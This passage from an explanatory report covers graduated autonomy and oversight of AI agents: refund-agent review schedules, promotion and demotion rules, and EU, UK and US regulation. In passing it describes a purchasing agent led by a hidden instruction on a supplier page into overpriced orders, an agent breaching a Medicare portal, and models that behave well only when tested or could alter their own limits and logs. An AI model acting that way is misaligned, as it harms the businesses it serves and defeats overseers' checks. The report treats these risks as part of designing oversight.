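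The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If clerks stop only a share d of the errors in what they review, and the missed ones do not spread, the numerator becomes c − dh. When clerks stop 60 per cent of errors, the best share without review rises from 0.78 to 0.91. When they stop 15 per cent, the formula gives more than 1, which means that requiring their approval is not worthwhile for any decision.

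The model also doesn't allow errors to be corrected afterwards. Suppose reviewers later examine 20 per cent of the unapproved decisions, with the same catch and recovery rates as in the cost comparison. The savings and cost of these reviews nearly cancel out, and the best share moves only from 0.78 to 0.79. Later review could matter much more by lowering β, because a reviewer who finds a fault early stops it from spreading. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. Before the monthly review, the agent places 40 orders, each within its limit, at 20 per cent above the market price. A weekly review would have stopped it after about ten orders.

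Finally, the formula gives a share but doesn't identify which decisions belong in it, and the 2,200 approvals would be most useful for the largest or most doubtful refunds. Darapaneni and colleagues add two constraints that favour a schedule. The law may require a person to decide on some actions whatever the cost, and an organisation has a limited number of reviewers. If the retailer's clerks can handle 1,500 approvals a month, the agent has to decide at least 85 per cent of requests alone, or customers will have to wait.

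### A schedule for the refund agent

The schedule below is illustrative and its figures are invented; it is not a published standard. It has four levels of autonomy for refund decisions and assumes that 4,000 of the 10,000 requests are for $50 or less. Refunds above a level's limit still go to a clerk first.

| | Level 1: proposes only | Level 2: decides up to $50 | Level 3: decides up to $200 | Level 4: decides up to $2,000 |
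|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without approval each month | 0 | 4,000 | 8,500 | 9,900 |
| Record kept | The proposal, what the clerk saw, and the clerk's answer | Also every lookup and the policy version, in a log the agent cannot change | Also a monthly comparison with the bank's payments | The comparison with the bank is daily |
| Automated checks | Amount and return period | Also delivery dates against the courier's records, once a day | The courier check comes before payment, and software adds up refunds per customer | Also a ceiling on each day's total refunds |
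| Review rate after the decision | None, but clerks face planted errors | 10% | 10% | 10% up to $200, 50% above |
| Maximum detection delay | 14 days | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Power to halt | Any clerk | Any reviewer, in office hours | Any reviewer, and software stops payments when checks fail | Also a person on call day and night |
| Who may raise the limits | Customer-service manager | Customer-service manager | The manager and the finance director together | The finance director, if internal audit agrees |

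Any refund reviewer may lower the limits at any level, but the agent can never change them. The samples for later review include refusals as well as payments.

The detection delays apply to a fault that affects one decision in 200 and is missed by the automated checks. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the errors they open, they will find the fault within the stated time in at least 95 cases out of 100. At level 1, even clerks who recognise 15 per cent would meet the 14-day limit if someone looks for patterns in their rejections. By the end of the detection delay, the fault would have cost the retailer about $1,100 at level 2 and $2,900 at level 3.

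At level 4, refunds above $200 have a higher review rate because they average $600. If reviewers check half of them, a fault confined to large refunds would cost about $3,600 before it was found and last up to 26 days. If they check only 10 per cent, it could cost over $21,000 and last five months.

People do less work in total as the agent gains autonomy, although they do more of it after the agent has acted. At two minutes per review, approvals and later reviews together take about 333 hours a month at level 1, 213 at level 2, 78 at level 3 and 55 at level 4. Some published schemes reduce later review as well. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) presents a design for agents that repair computer networks. People review the agent's work afterwards at the "monitored" level, and at the next level the agent handles approved categories without human involvement. The refund schedule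 keeps later review at its highest level because, without it, nobody would notice a fault that the automated checks miss.

By one benchmark, the schedule's later reviews cost too much. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow Gordon and Loeb's result from information security that the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. At level 3, the agent's errors cost about $3,400 a month, which would justify at most $1,260 of supervision, but the 850 later reviews cost $1,700. A retailer that cared only about this loss should review less. The extra reviews make sense if the retailer also wants to find unfamiliar faults, or to count what customers lose when the agent wrongly refuses them.

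### Earning a higher level

Before moving the agent from level 3 to level 4, the retailer can calculate how accurate the agent must be on large refunds for the change to save money. Approving 1,400 large refunds in advance costs $4,200 a month, including the cost of delay, while reviewing half of them afterwards costs $1,400. But clerks who approve refunds in advance stop 60 per cent of the losses, and later reviewers recover only 36 per cent. With these figures, level 4 is cheaper if the agent gets fewer than about 1.4 per cent of large refunds wrong.

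To show this with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers who recognise 80 per cent of errors would have to check about 270 of the agent's proposals for large refunds and find no errors. An agent that is wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases would pass this test only about one time in three. The retailer could get the same confidence by reviewing 950 proposals and finding no more than five errors, and the same agent would then pass about four times in five. The clerks see 1,400 such proposals a month at level 3, so this larger test could take less than a month.

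Several proposals set promotion rules without this calculation. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with errors below a threshold and no critical errors. Cycles are a poor unit of evidence, since eight cycles of 20 refunds each contain only 160 decisions. *HAIF* also sets a more useful condition, that the organisation confirms it can staff the checks required at the new level.

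*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tracks how often people correct an agent, separately for each skill. The agent gains autonomy if its correction rate is low and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, its work meets a quality threshold (where a validated scoring method exists), and a person signs off. Read literally, this rule means that an agent people have never had to correct can never gain autonomy, because its correction rate cannot fall.

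Weber and Taneja also recognise that a low correction rate may only reflect careless review, and they recommend occasionally planting errors. Their pilot measured the quality of an AI system's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with another AI model as judge. It did not test whether the promotion rules select agents that go on to perform well.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also requires a person to authorise each promotion and forbids agents from setting their own autonomy. Without these rules, promotion tends to happen informally. For example, Claude Code's users let it run without approvals more often as they gained experience, and nobody had to show that its error rate justified the change.

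### Losing a level

Demotion should be quicker than promotion because a faulty agent left in place loses the retailer money with every wrong refund, while demoting a sound one only means clerks spend some extra hours on approvals. *HAIF* lets any team member demote a system without formal approval, and requires immediate demotion after a critical error. Weber and Taneja have software demote the agent when its correction rate passes a limit. They use a rate so that occasional errors don't keep moving the agent between levels.

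Suppose the retailer's agent reaches level 4 in April. The next few months might go like this:

- In May, the supplier replaces the underlying model. Refunds above $200 go back to the clerks until the new version passes the 950-case test.
- In July, a reviewer finds that the agent has paid some customers twice. The reviewer halts it. The retailer repairs the fault, searches earlier refunds for the same error and restarts the agent at level 2. It has to qualify again for each higher level.
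- In September, the retailer wants the agent to handle exchanges too. It starts at level 1 for exchanges and keeps its existing level for refunds.

The retailer demotes the agent in May because a clean record covers only the version that produced it. In Shajari's terms, the April reviews are still valid evidence but no longer apply. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, similarly demotes an agent automatically if a model upgrade worsens its results on a set of standard tasks. An environment can change too. In Shajari's example, an unaltered trading agent loses authority during a severe market disruption because its tests assumed calmer conditions.

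Demotion can be partial. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, people can narrow the range of cases that an automated routine handles, and the excluded cases go back to closer supervision without further authorisation. If the retailer discovers a problem with orders that arrive in two parcels, it can send the 1,000 monthly requests about those orders to clerks and leave the other 9,000 with the agent.

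A lower limit must also apply to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Shajari describes a trading agent that gets an order approved and places it in a queue. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. A program that only checks whether the order was once approved will still carry it out. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any action approved under an old number. His test with a simulated broker shows that the software can refuse outdated orders, but it doesn't measure how much harm this would prevent in practice. If a reviewer demotes the refund agent at 6 p.m., the payment software should apply the new limit to the refunds that the bank will send at midnight.

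Lower levels need more staff, which is easy to overlook when planning for emergencies. A drop from level 4 to level 1 adds about 278 hours of work a month, more than one and a half full-time jobs. If the extra staff are not available, customers wait, or clerks hurry through the queue and approve most of it unread. *HAIF* also calls for demotion when an organisation lacks the capacity to check a system's work. For the refund agent, this would make the shortage worse, because level 3 takes 78 hours of review and level 4 takes 55. The retailer would do better to give the agent fewer requests, or to hold some refunds until reviewers catch up.

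### Earned autonomy and dimensional governance

The Singapore Consensus of 2026 contains the same basic principle. Its companion report on AI agents says that organisations may relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It also recommends that human intervention depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, which is close to basing oversight on both autonomy and stakes. It cites an example from Amazon Web Services in which a system's autonomy is automatically reduced after a security event.

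The principle does not specify how much reliability is enough, or what should replace the approvals that an organisation drops. The schedule sets both for one retailer, but it depends on invented costs and would differ for a hospital or a bank. The companion report concludes that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. But according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If that is right, slow promotion has a drawback, although a model that can handle a task may not yet have a record of doing so reliably.

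In the schedule, the agent's level changes only when someone changes it. Engin and Hand's proposal, dimensional governance, would have organisations keep tracking where a system stands, because it can gain authority without any formal decision. They suggest that a hospital measure how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. If the rate falls towards zero, the system may in practice be making the decisions, and safeguards designed for an adviser are no longer enough.

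For the retailer, this would mean watching the clerks' rejection rate at levels 1 to 3 and using planted errors to find out why it falls. If the clerks have stopped checking, the agent is already operating at a higher level of autonomy, and the retailer should apply that level's after-the-fact reviews even though it never promoted the agent. Engin and Hand also describe a "verification-to-delegation" threshold, where people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. The schedule crosses it at level 2. They concede that no standard way yet exists to measure a system's position on their three dimensions, so for now a regulator could more easily use their proposal as a list of things to watch than as a formula.

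### Should the top of the scale exist?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that no amount of supervision can justify full autonomy. They examined how 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, are affected as people give up control. They found that giving up control can improve helpfulness and efficiency but increases risks to safety, security and privacy, and they saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

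Mitchell and colleagues define a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. The refund agent would not qualify even at level 4, because it chooses among tools that its developers gave it. Mitchell and colleagues prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control, so someone who shares their view could accept the schedule. Coding agents are harder to classify because their table puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, even one inside a sealed container, while their definition would exclude an agent that stays within its constraints.

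They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, news and earlier research, and did not measure harm at different levels of autonomy. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible for a given task, since people have fewer chances to catch a mistake, but it does not hold across tasks, as the meeting reminders show. The missile alarm is a good argument for human checks where an error would be catastrophic, but less so where an error would cost $180.

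*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies that the agents it proposes would act within a delegated scope, with authenticated credentials and duties to the people they serve, though it accepts that collusion between agents and cascading failures remain dangers. This hardly contradicts Mitchell and colleagues, because neither side defends agents without limits. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes a milder objection, that full autonomy in complex settings is premature "at this stage of development". A good track record could eventually answer that objection, but it would not satisfy Mitchell and colleagues, who would keep some human control even over an AI with general human-level abilities.

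Their objection still holds for one kind of agent, the kind that can alter its limits, its log or the means of stopping it. Every level of the schedule depends on the agent being unable to do so. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers decide what code an agent can use at lower levels of autonomy, but that an agent which writes its own code can create unforeseen security holes. If the refund agent could rewrite the payment software, even reviewing every decision would not make it safe, because the reviewers would be relying on records and controls that the agent could change.

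### A good record and a new situation

An agent earns promotion on past cases, but later cases may differ. The schedule handles changes that someone notices, such as a new model or task, better than gradual ones. For example, fraudsters may learn that the agent pays claims below $200 without approval and write their messages accordingly. The error rate will then rise even though the model, tools and policy have not changed. Random reviews can reveal this, but only after some losses.

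Good performance on $80 refunds is also little evidence that an agent will handle $1,500 refunds well after promotion, since larger refunds may involve different products and more determined fraudsters. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by testing the agent's proposals for large refunds while clerks still have to approve them, as in the 950-case test.

That test would not expose an agent that behaves well only while it has little authority or knows that it is being tested. According to the Singapore Consensus, models that recognise evaluations are already a problem for safety testing, and its companion report says that its principles do not address agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals. Reviewing a random sample of live decisions helps, because the agent cannot tell which ones people will check, but it does not protect against a disastrous action that the agent takes only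 once. For such actions, the retailer has to rely on limits that stay in place no matter how many clean reviews the agent has had.

### Splitting and relabelling

A threshold gives organisations a reason to stay just below it, for example by describing a system as an adviser to avoid the duties that come with a decision-maker. Engin and Hand cite credit-scoring programs that began as "decision-support tools" and gradually took over the decision as staff deferred to them. Nobody planned for that label to become wrong, but a company could also choose a misleading one on purpose. The best safeguard is to base the level on what reviewers actually catch, and to have an outsider test it. This works for decisions that people are supposed to approve, as long as the outsider has access to them.

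A customer can split a $600 claim into four claims of $150 to avoid a limit, and a retailer can split one agent into five so that each stays below a limit on monthly volume. Adding up amounts by customer and order, and counting all agents that act for the same retailer as one system, prevents both. A limit on each action is not enough, since Darapaneni and colleagues' purchasing agent placed 40 overpriced orders that were all within the limit.

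Dividing the work among agents can also add errors. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent in a chain loses 3 per cent of what the person intended, a chain of five loses about 14 per cent and a chain of ten about 26 per cent. They recommend that no agent pass on more authority than it received. A retailer that splits its system should therefore supervise the whole chain as closely as the final payment requires, even if each agent does only a small part of the work.

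A smoother scale would weaken the incentive. At level 4, the review rate jumps from 10 to 50 per cent at $200. The retailer could instead review each refund with a probability equal to its amount divided by $1,200, with a minimum of 10 per cent. A $199 refund and a $201 refund would then both have about a 17 per cent chance of review, and reviewers would see every refund of $1,200 or more. There would still be fixed thresholds for when a clerk must approve a refund and when the retailer must keep someone on call. People will continue to adjust their behaviour to those thresholds, so whoever supervises the retailer should look closely at cases just below them.

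## What do existing rules require?

The retailer's schedule bases the level of supervision on the agent's autonomy and the money at stake. Laws more often base their requirements on what a system decides and about whom. The EU AI Act places few requirements on a company whose agent pays refunds, but many on one whose agent decides who may buy on credit.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, if the retailer sells in Europe, its refund agent is subject to data protection law, and customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system. The paper classes the agent as "high-risk", the most heavily regulated category of permitted systems, if the retailer uses it for credit or insurance decisions. It classes an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk from the outset.

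The AI Act therefore does not oblige the retailer to review any of its 10,000 refund decisions, before or afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that, for software agents that are not high-risk, no EU law requires anyone to ensure in advance that normal use will not harm people. The Cyber Resilience Act can require the refund agent to withstand attackers, but a secure agent can still mix up delivery dates. Customers who lose money can still make ordinary claims under consumer law.

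A supplier can also take on high-risk duties without meaning to. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft Commission guidance on multi-purpose systems, including platforms for agents. Suppliers of these systems would have to meet the high-risk duties unless they consistently excluded high-risk uses in their technical documents, marketing and contracts.

Suppose the retailer now lets its agent decide which customers may pay for a sofa in monthly instalments. This is a decision about creditworthiness, so the high-risk rules cover it.

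### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
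- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Developers must make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", with measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The retailer's schedule follows a similar principle, but Article 14 sets no levels, review rates or maximum delays. European standards bodies are working out the detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that a draft international guide to human oversight assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. This assumption fits the clerk's screen better than a group of agents that pass work among themselves.

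Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 14 expressly requires people to confirm a result before the organisation acts on it. At least two competent people must confirm the match separately. The law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The Act allows some approval after the fact. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use biometric identification to search recorded material for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They may request it up to 48 hours afterwards. If the request fails, they must stop and delete the data. Deletion is only a partial remedy because the officers have already seen the match.

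Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who can report a fault in the instalment decisions but cannot get anyone to stop the agent would probably not meet this standard. The retailer must also tell customers that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Otherwise, few would know to challenge a decision.

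### Logs and monitoring

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs are meant to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the developer's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for developers.

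Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to catch rare faults. If reviewers open 5 per cent of the retailer's decisions and recognise 80 per cent of the errors in them, they take 25 months on average to find a fault that affects one decision in 10,000. If the retailer deleted its logs after six months, it would have lost the records of most of the affected decisions by the time reviewers found the fault.

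Logs may also omit what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from confusion about who does what, or from oversight that nobody carries out. A log may show a clerk's approval at 10:42 but not whether the clerk opened the customer's file.

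*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes recording the notice that the responsible person received, their decision, their reasons and the outcome. Without these records, a company can show that it designed an oversight system but not that anyone used it. Reviewers can write reasons as carelessly as they click "approve", however, so testing them with planted errors would still be useful.

Deployers must monitor high-risk systems in operation. If they have reason to think that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) treats suspension as an absolute duty, whereas most of a deployer's other duties are duties of care. If a reviewer finds that the instalment agent rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin,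 the retailer cannot leave it running until the next monthly meeting.

Developers must also supervise their products after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this monitoring is meant to let developers improve their systems and correct problems in time, and is especially important for systems that continue to learn.

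Pooling data in this way could shorten the detection delay. Suppose 50 retailers use the same agent and each makes 10,000 decisions a month. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 occurs once a month at each retailer but 50 times a month across all of them. If reviewers still check 5 per cent of decisions and recognise 80 per cent of the errors in them, the average time to discovery falls from 25 months to about two weeks, provided the retailers share what their reviewers find.

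### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit decisions
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices like the eye-surgery robot.

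The delay covers Article 14 and the duties on logs and deployers. It does not directly cover the developer's duties to monitor systems and report incidents, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But these duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed, so the duties will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Some systems will stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

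If the instalment agent goes on sale in November 2027, the retailer might therefore use it for years without having these duties. But suppliers of AI agents often replace the underlying model, and the regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

### Would later review alone satisfy Article 14?

A monthly audit by people who cannot halt the agent would not satisfy Article 14, which requires a way to intervene. Later review combined with monitoring and a working stop button is more likely to comply. Article 14 does not mention approval of each decision outside biometric identification, and it provides for overseers to "reverse" an output, which they can do only after the system has produced it.

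According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. If that risk is acceptable without prior approval, Article 14 does not require such approval. If the risk is unacceptable, as it may be for irreversible actions, the organisation needs real-time measures, such as confirmation before high-impact actions and limits that it can adjust. The paper suggests that agents may need later review, real-time oversight and continuous monitoring together. This is one group of specialists' interpretation, and when they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

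The instalment agent shows why one kind of oversight may be insufficient. If it wrongly refuses a customer, the retailer can offer the loan a few days later. If it lends $5,000 to someone who cannot repay, the customer may be in debt for years. That is a reason to have a clerk approve large loans. But the clerk would probably not notice that the agent refuses older applicants more often than younger ones with the same finances, because noticing this requires comparing many decisions.

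*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that, while a decision awaits approval, an agent continue with any work that does not depend on it. While the clerk considers the loan, the agent could check whether the sofa is in stock. The paper also proposes more oversight when a credit score is close to the cut-off, where an error is more likely to change the result. Both ideas would make better use of the clerks' time, but the paper reports no test of either.

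The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot satisfy the Act if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace, because its developer cannot show that it still meets the requirements it met at the start. It recommends saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, and using software to compare its behaviour with an approved baseline. Without those versions, a reviewer who saw more refusals in May than in April might not be able to tell whether the agent or the applicants had changed.

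### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, regardless of the AI Act's risk categories. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a $180 refund is a more doubtful case, but closing an account with money in it would probably qualify.

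A company may still make such decisions automatically if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if a person is meaningfully involved in it. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee routinely apply the machine's answer. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

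A decision may therefore count as automated even if a person formally approved it in advance. If the clerks who caught only 15 per cent of planted errors also approved the instalment decisions, a regulator could reasonably treat those decisions as automated.

Reviewing a sample does not take the retailer's decisions outside Article 22 either. If it reviews 500 of 10,000 credit decisions a month later, all 10,000 will still have taken effect without human involvement. The retailer can therefore lawfully rely on later review only if one of the exceptions applies.

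Under the contract and consent exceptions, though, Article 22 relies on a kind of review after the decision. The customer chooses which case a person must review, so the retailer cannot refuse because it has already finished its monthly sample. The retailer still needs the sample, because customers who receive loans they cannot afford are unlikely to complain at the time.

The contract exception can be hard to use because the automated decision must be necessary, and the retailer could employ people to decide. In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing the exception even where a person could have made the decision.

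Britain has moved further towards review after the fact. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if the company tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so having a person approve decisions without really reviewing them does not avoid these rules either.

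### Vehicles and trading

Nobody can approve each steering movement of a self-driving car or each order from a program that trades in milliseconds, so regulators have had to supervise these systems in other ways.

In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes under a standing order, which is stricter at higher levels of automation. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a crash counts if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For driver assistance at SAE level 2, where a person must supervise constantly, companies must report only crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, at levels 3 to 5, they must also report crashes that cause more than $1,000 of property damage.

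This is one of the clearest existing examples of a duty that grows with autonomy. But crash reports reveal little about near misses, and calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how far the vehicles drove. A company with 100 reported crashes may be safer than one with ten if its cars drove 50 times as far.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines testing in advance with monitoring on the road. As Reed and colleagues explain, it provides for certifying vehicles and their operators, including what amounts to a driving test for the vehicle. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government must monitor how they perform and publish an annual report. The Act leaves much of the detail about what companies must report, and how quickly, to regulations and the conditions of each authorisation.

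Reed and colleagues similarly suggest that other autonomous AI should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. If an employee gets 0.2 per cent of refunds wrong and an AI agent gets 0.5 per cent wrong, the agent fails this standard, even if it is much cheaper. They accept that society may want exceptions. For instance, a diagnostic system slightly less accurate than a specialist might be worth using if specialists are scarce and patients would otherwise wait a long time.

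EU rules for algorithmic trading come closest to level 4 of the retailer's schedule. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms to set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before their programs send them. Firms must monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Once a year, they must assess their own systems and controls, and senior management must approve the resulting report.

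These duties apply once a firm engages in algorithmic trading, which it must report to its regulator and the trading venue. The regulator can then demand details of the firm's strategies and controls. No person has to approve individual orders, but the limits and the kill function operate before or during trading, so the annual assessment is never the market's only protection. The kill function has the same weakness as the clerk's stop button, because it cannot cancel a completed trade.

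### Reporting deadlines

Companies must also report some failures to the authorities. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable AI models. The "critical safety incidents" they must report concern catastrophic risks, such as loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, so mistaken refunds issued by an AI agent would be unlikely to qualify.

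For high-risk systems in the EU, the European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines that depend on the harm. The table includes the vehicle and trading rules for comparison.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
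| | A widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| US driver assistance | A serious crash | 5 days |
| US automated driving | A serious crash | 5 days |
| | A lesser crash with more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly |
| EU trading | Suspected market abuse | Without delay |
| California, frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
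| New York, frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines set the latest developers can report an incident, but they must report as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. They may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate and correct the fault, but they have to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Rewriting the instalment agent overnight, for example, might destroy the evidence of why it refused people, so the developer should halt the agent and preserve a copy first.

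Such a deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it does not shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI had documented its agent's breach of the Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired two weeks before that email. It would not have affected the 54 days before 12 August, when the company may not have known about the breach.

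### What should the rules mandate?

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators already rely too much on reviewing past conduct, typically by examining what a company reports about itself. With autonomous AI, they argue, that information may be too incomplete to reveal a problem, and few people have the expertise to interpret it. They want reviewers to have live access to logs, test results and system documents, clear routes for escalating problems, and possibly the power to suspend a system.

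They expect software to do most of this work. The Mills Review, prepared for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2026, recommended that the regulator develop AI agents to help supervise firms. One reason is that many firms rely on the same models and cloud services. If a model update causes 30 retailers' agents to refuse valid refunds, each retailer may see only a few odd cases, but a supervisor with data from all 30 could notice the pattern on the first day.

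Their case against learning from past failures is weaker. They argue that an agent's decisions vary so much that a single breach is little help in predicting whether it will fail the same way again. That may be true of some failures, but a faulty date lookup produces the same mistake every time an order arrives in two parcels. Wang and colleagues looked back over 58 runs and found the same software crash in 26 of them. Live access could help a regulator find such faults sooner, but someone would still have to compare cases to recognise them.

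Reed and colleagues also identify an incentive for companies not to monitor their AI closely, since monitoring creates evidence against them and a company that barely looks can plead ignorance. For example, a bank that discovers bias while meeting one regulator's demands may find that it has also breached the GDPR and the AI Act. Britain's data protection regulator partly offsets this incentive by taking self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond. Requiring companies to review a minimum share of their AI's decisions would also help, because they could no longer gain by leaving those decisions unexamined.

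Anthropic's argument concerns a different rule. In its February 2026 study of deployed agents, it opposed requiring people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wanted policy to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer approval requirements, but Yan's experiment gives the argument some support. Participants who had to approve every action still let through about 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task. (Reed and colleagues' research had funding from Microsoft, which also sells agents.)

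The two positions agree on the main point, that people should be able to see what a system is doing while it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Reed and colleagues do not ask for approval of every action, and Anthropic does not argue that review afterwards is enough. They differ more on who should supervise. Reed and colleagues would involve regulators in continuous supervision, while Anthropic's recommendation could leave it to the companies that use the agents.

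Article 14 already requires much of what they agree on, at least for high-risk systems. Its weakness is that a company can install a dashboard and a stop button that nobody uses. A regulator could test whether these controls work by introducing a harmless fault into a copy of the instalment agent at two in the morning and timing how long the retailer takes to notice it and halt the agent.

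## Who answers for a decision that nobody approved?

A company can pass every test of its controls and still refuse someone money without any person having looked at the case. Some people object to this no matter how rarely the software is wrong. They believe anyone seriously affected by a decision is entitled to human judgement before it takes effect, and that a correction two months later does not make up for the lack of that judgement. If they are right, after-the-fact supervision is wrong for serious decisions, even where it catches more errors than prior approval.

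*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, reports that many governments have endorsed such a right, including the European Union, China, Canada and the United States. It describes three main forms. People might be able to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, they might be able to opt out and have a human decide instead, or a law might keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Opting out and exclusion guarantee human judgement beforehand, but a right to contest does not, so it is compatible with after-the-fact supervision.

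### The argument for human judgement first

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, sets out the main arguments for such a right before rejecting it. His example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

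Taylor could have given an official information the software lacked. Some writers think that a chance to explain oneself matters even when it changes nothing, because people who cannot answer for themselves lose some of their self-respect. Others hold that the state owes people reasons for its decisions, or that it should judge them on their own conduct rather than on statistics about people like them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

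The argument is stronger when the harm comes before the correction. A tenant who loses her home while the welfare office corrects its mistake has been harmed so that the office could save money on staff. On this view, somebody should have been willing to consider her case and put their name to the refusal before it affected her, so even a correct refusal can fail that standard.

Huq replies that people already shape every machine decision by designing the software and choosing its data, so the demand for a human decision is about when a person gets involved. He thinks the demand makes sense only if it means human judgement after the machine has classified someone. That judgement could come before or after the result takes effect.

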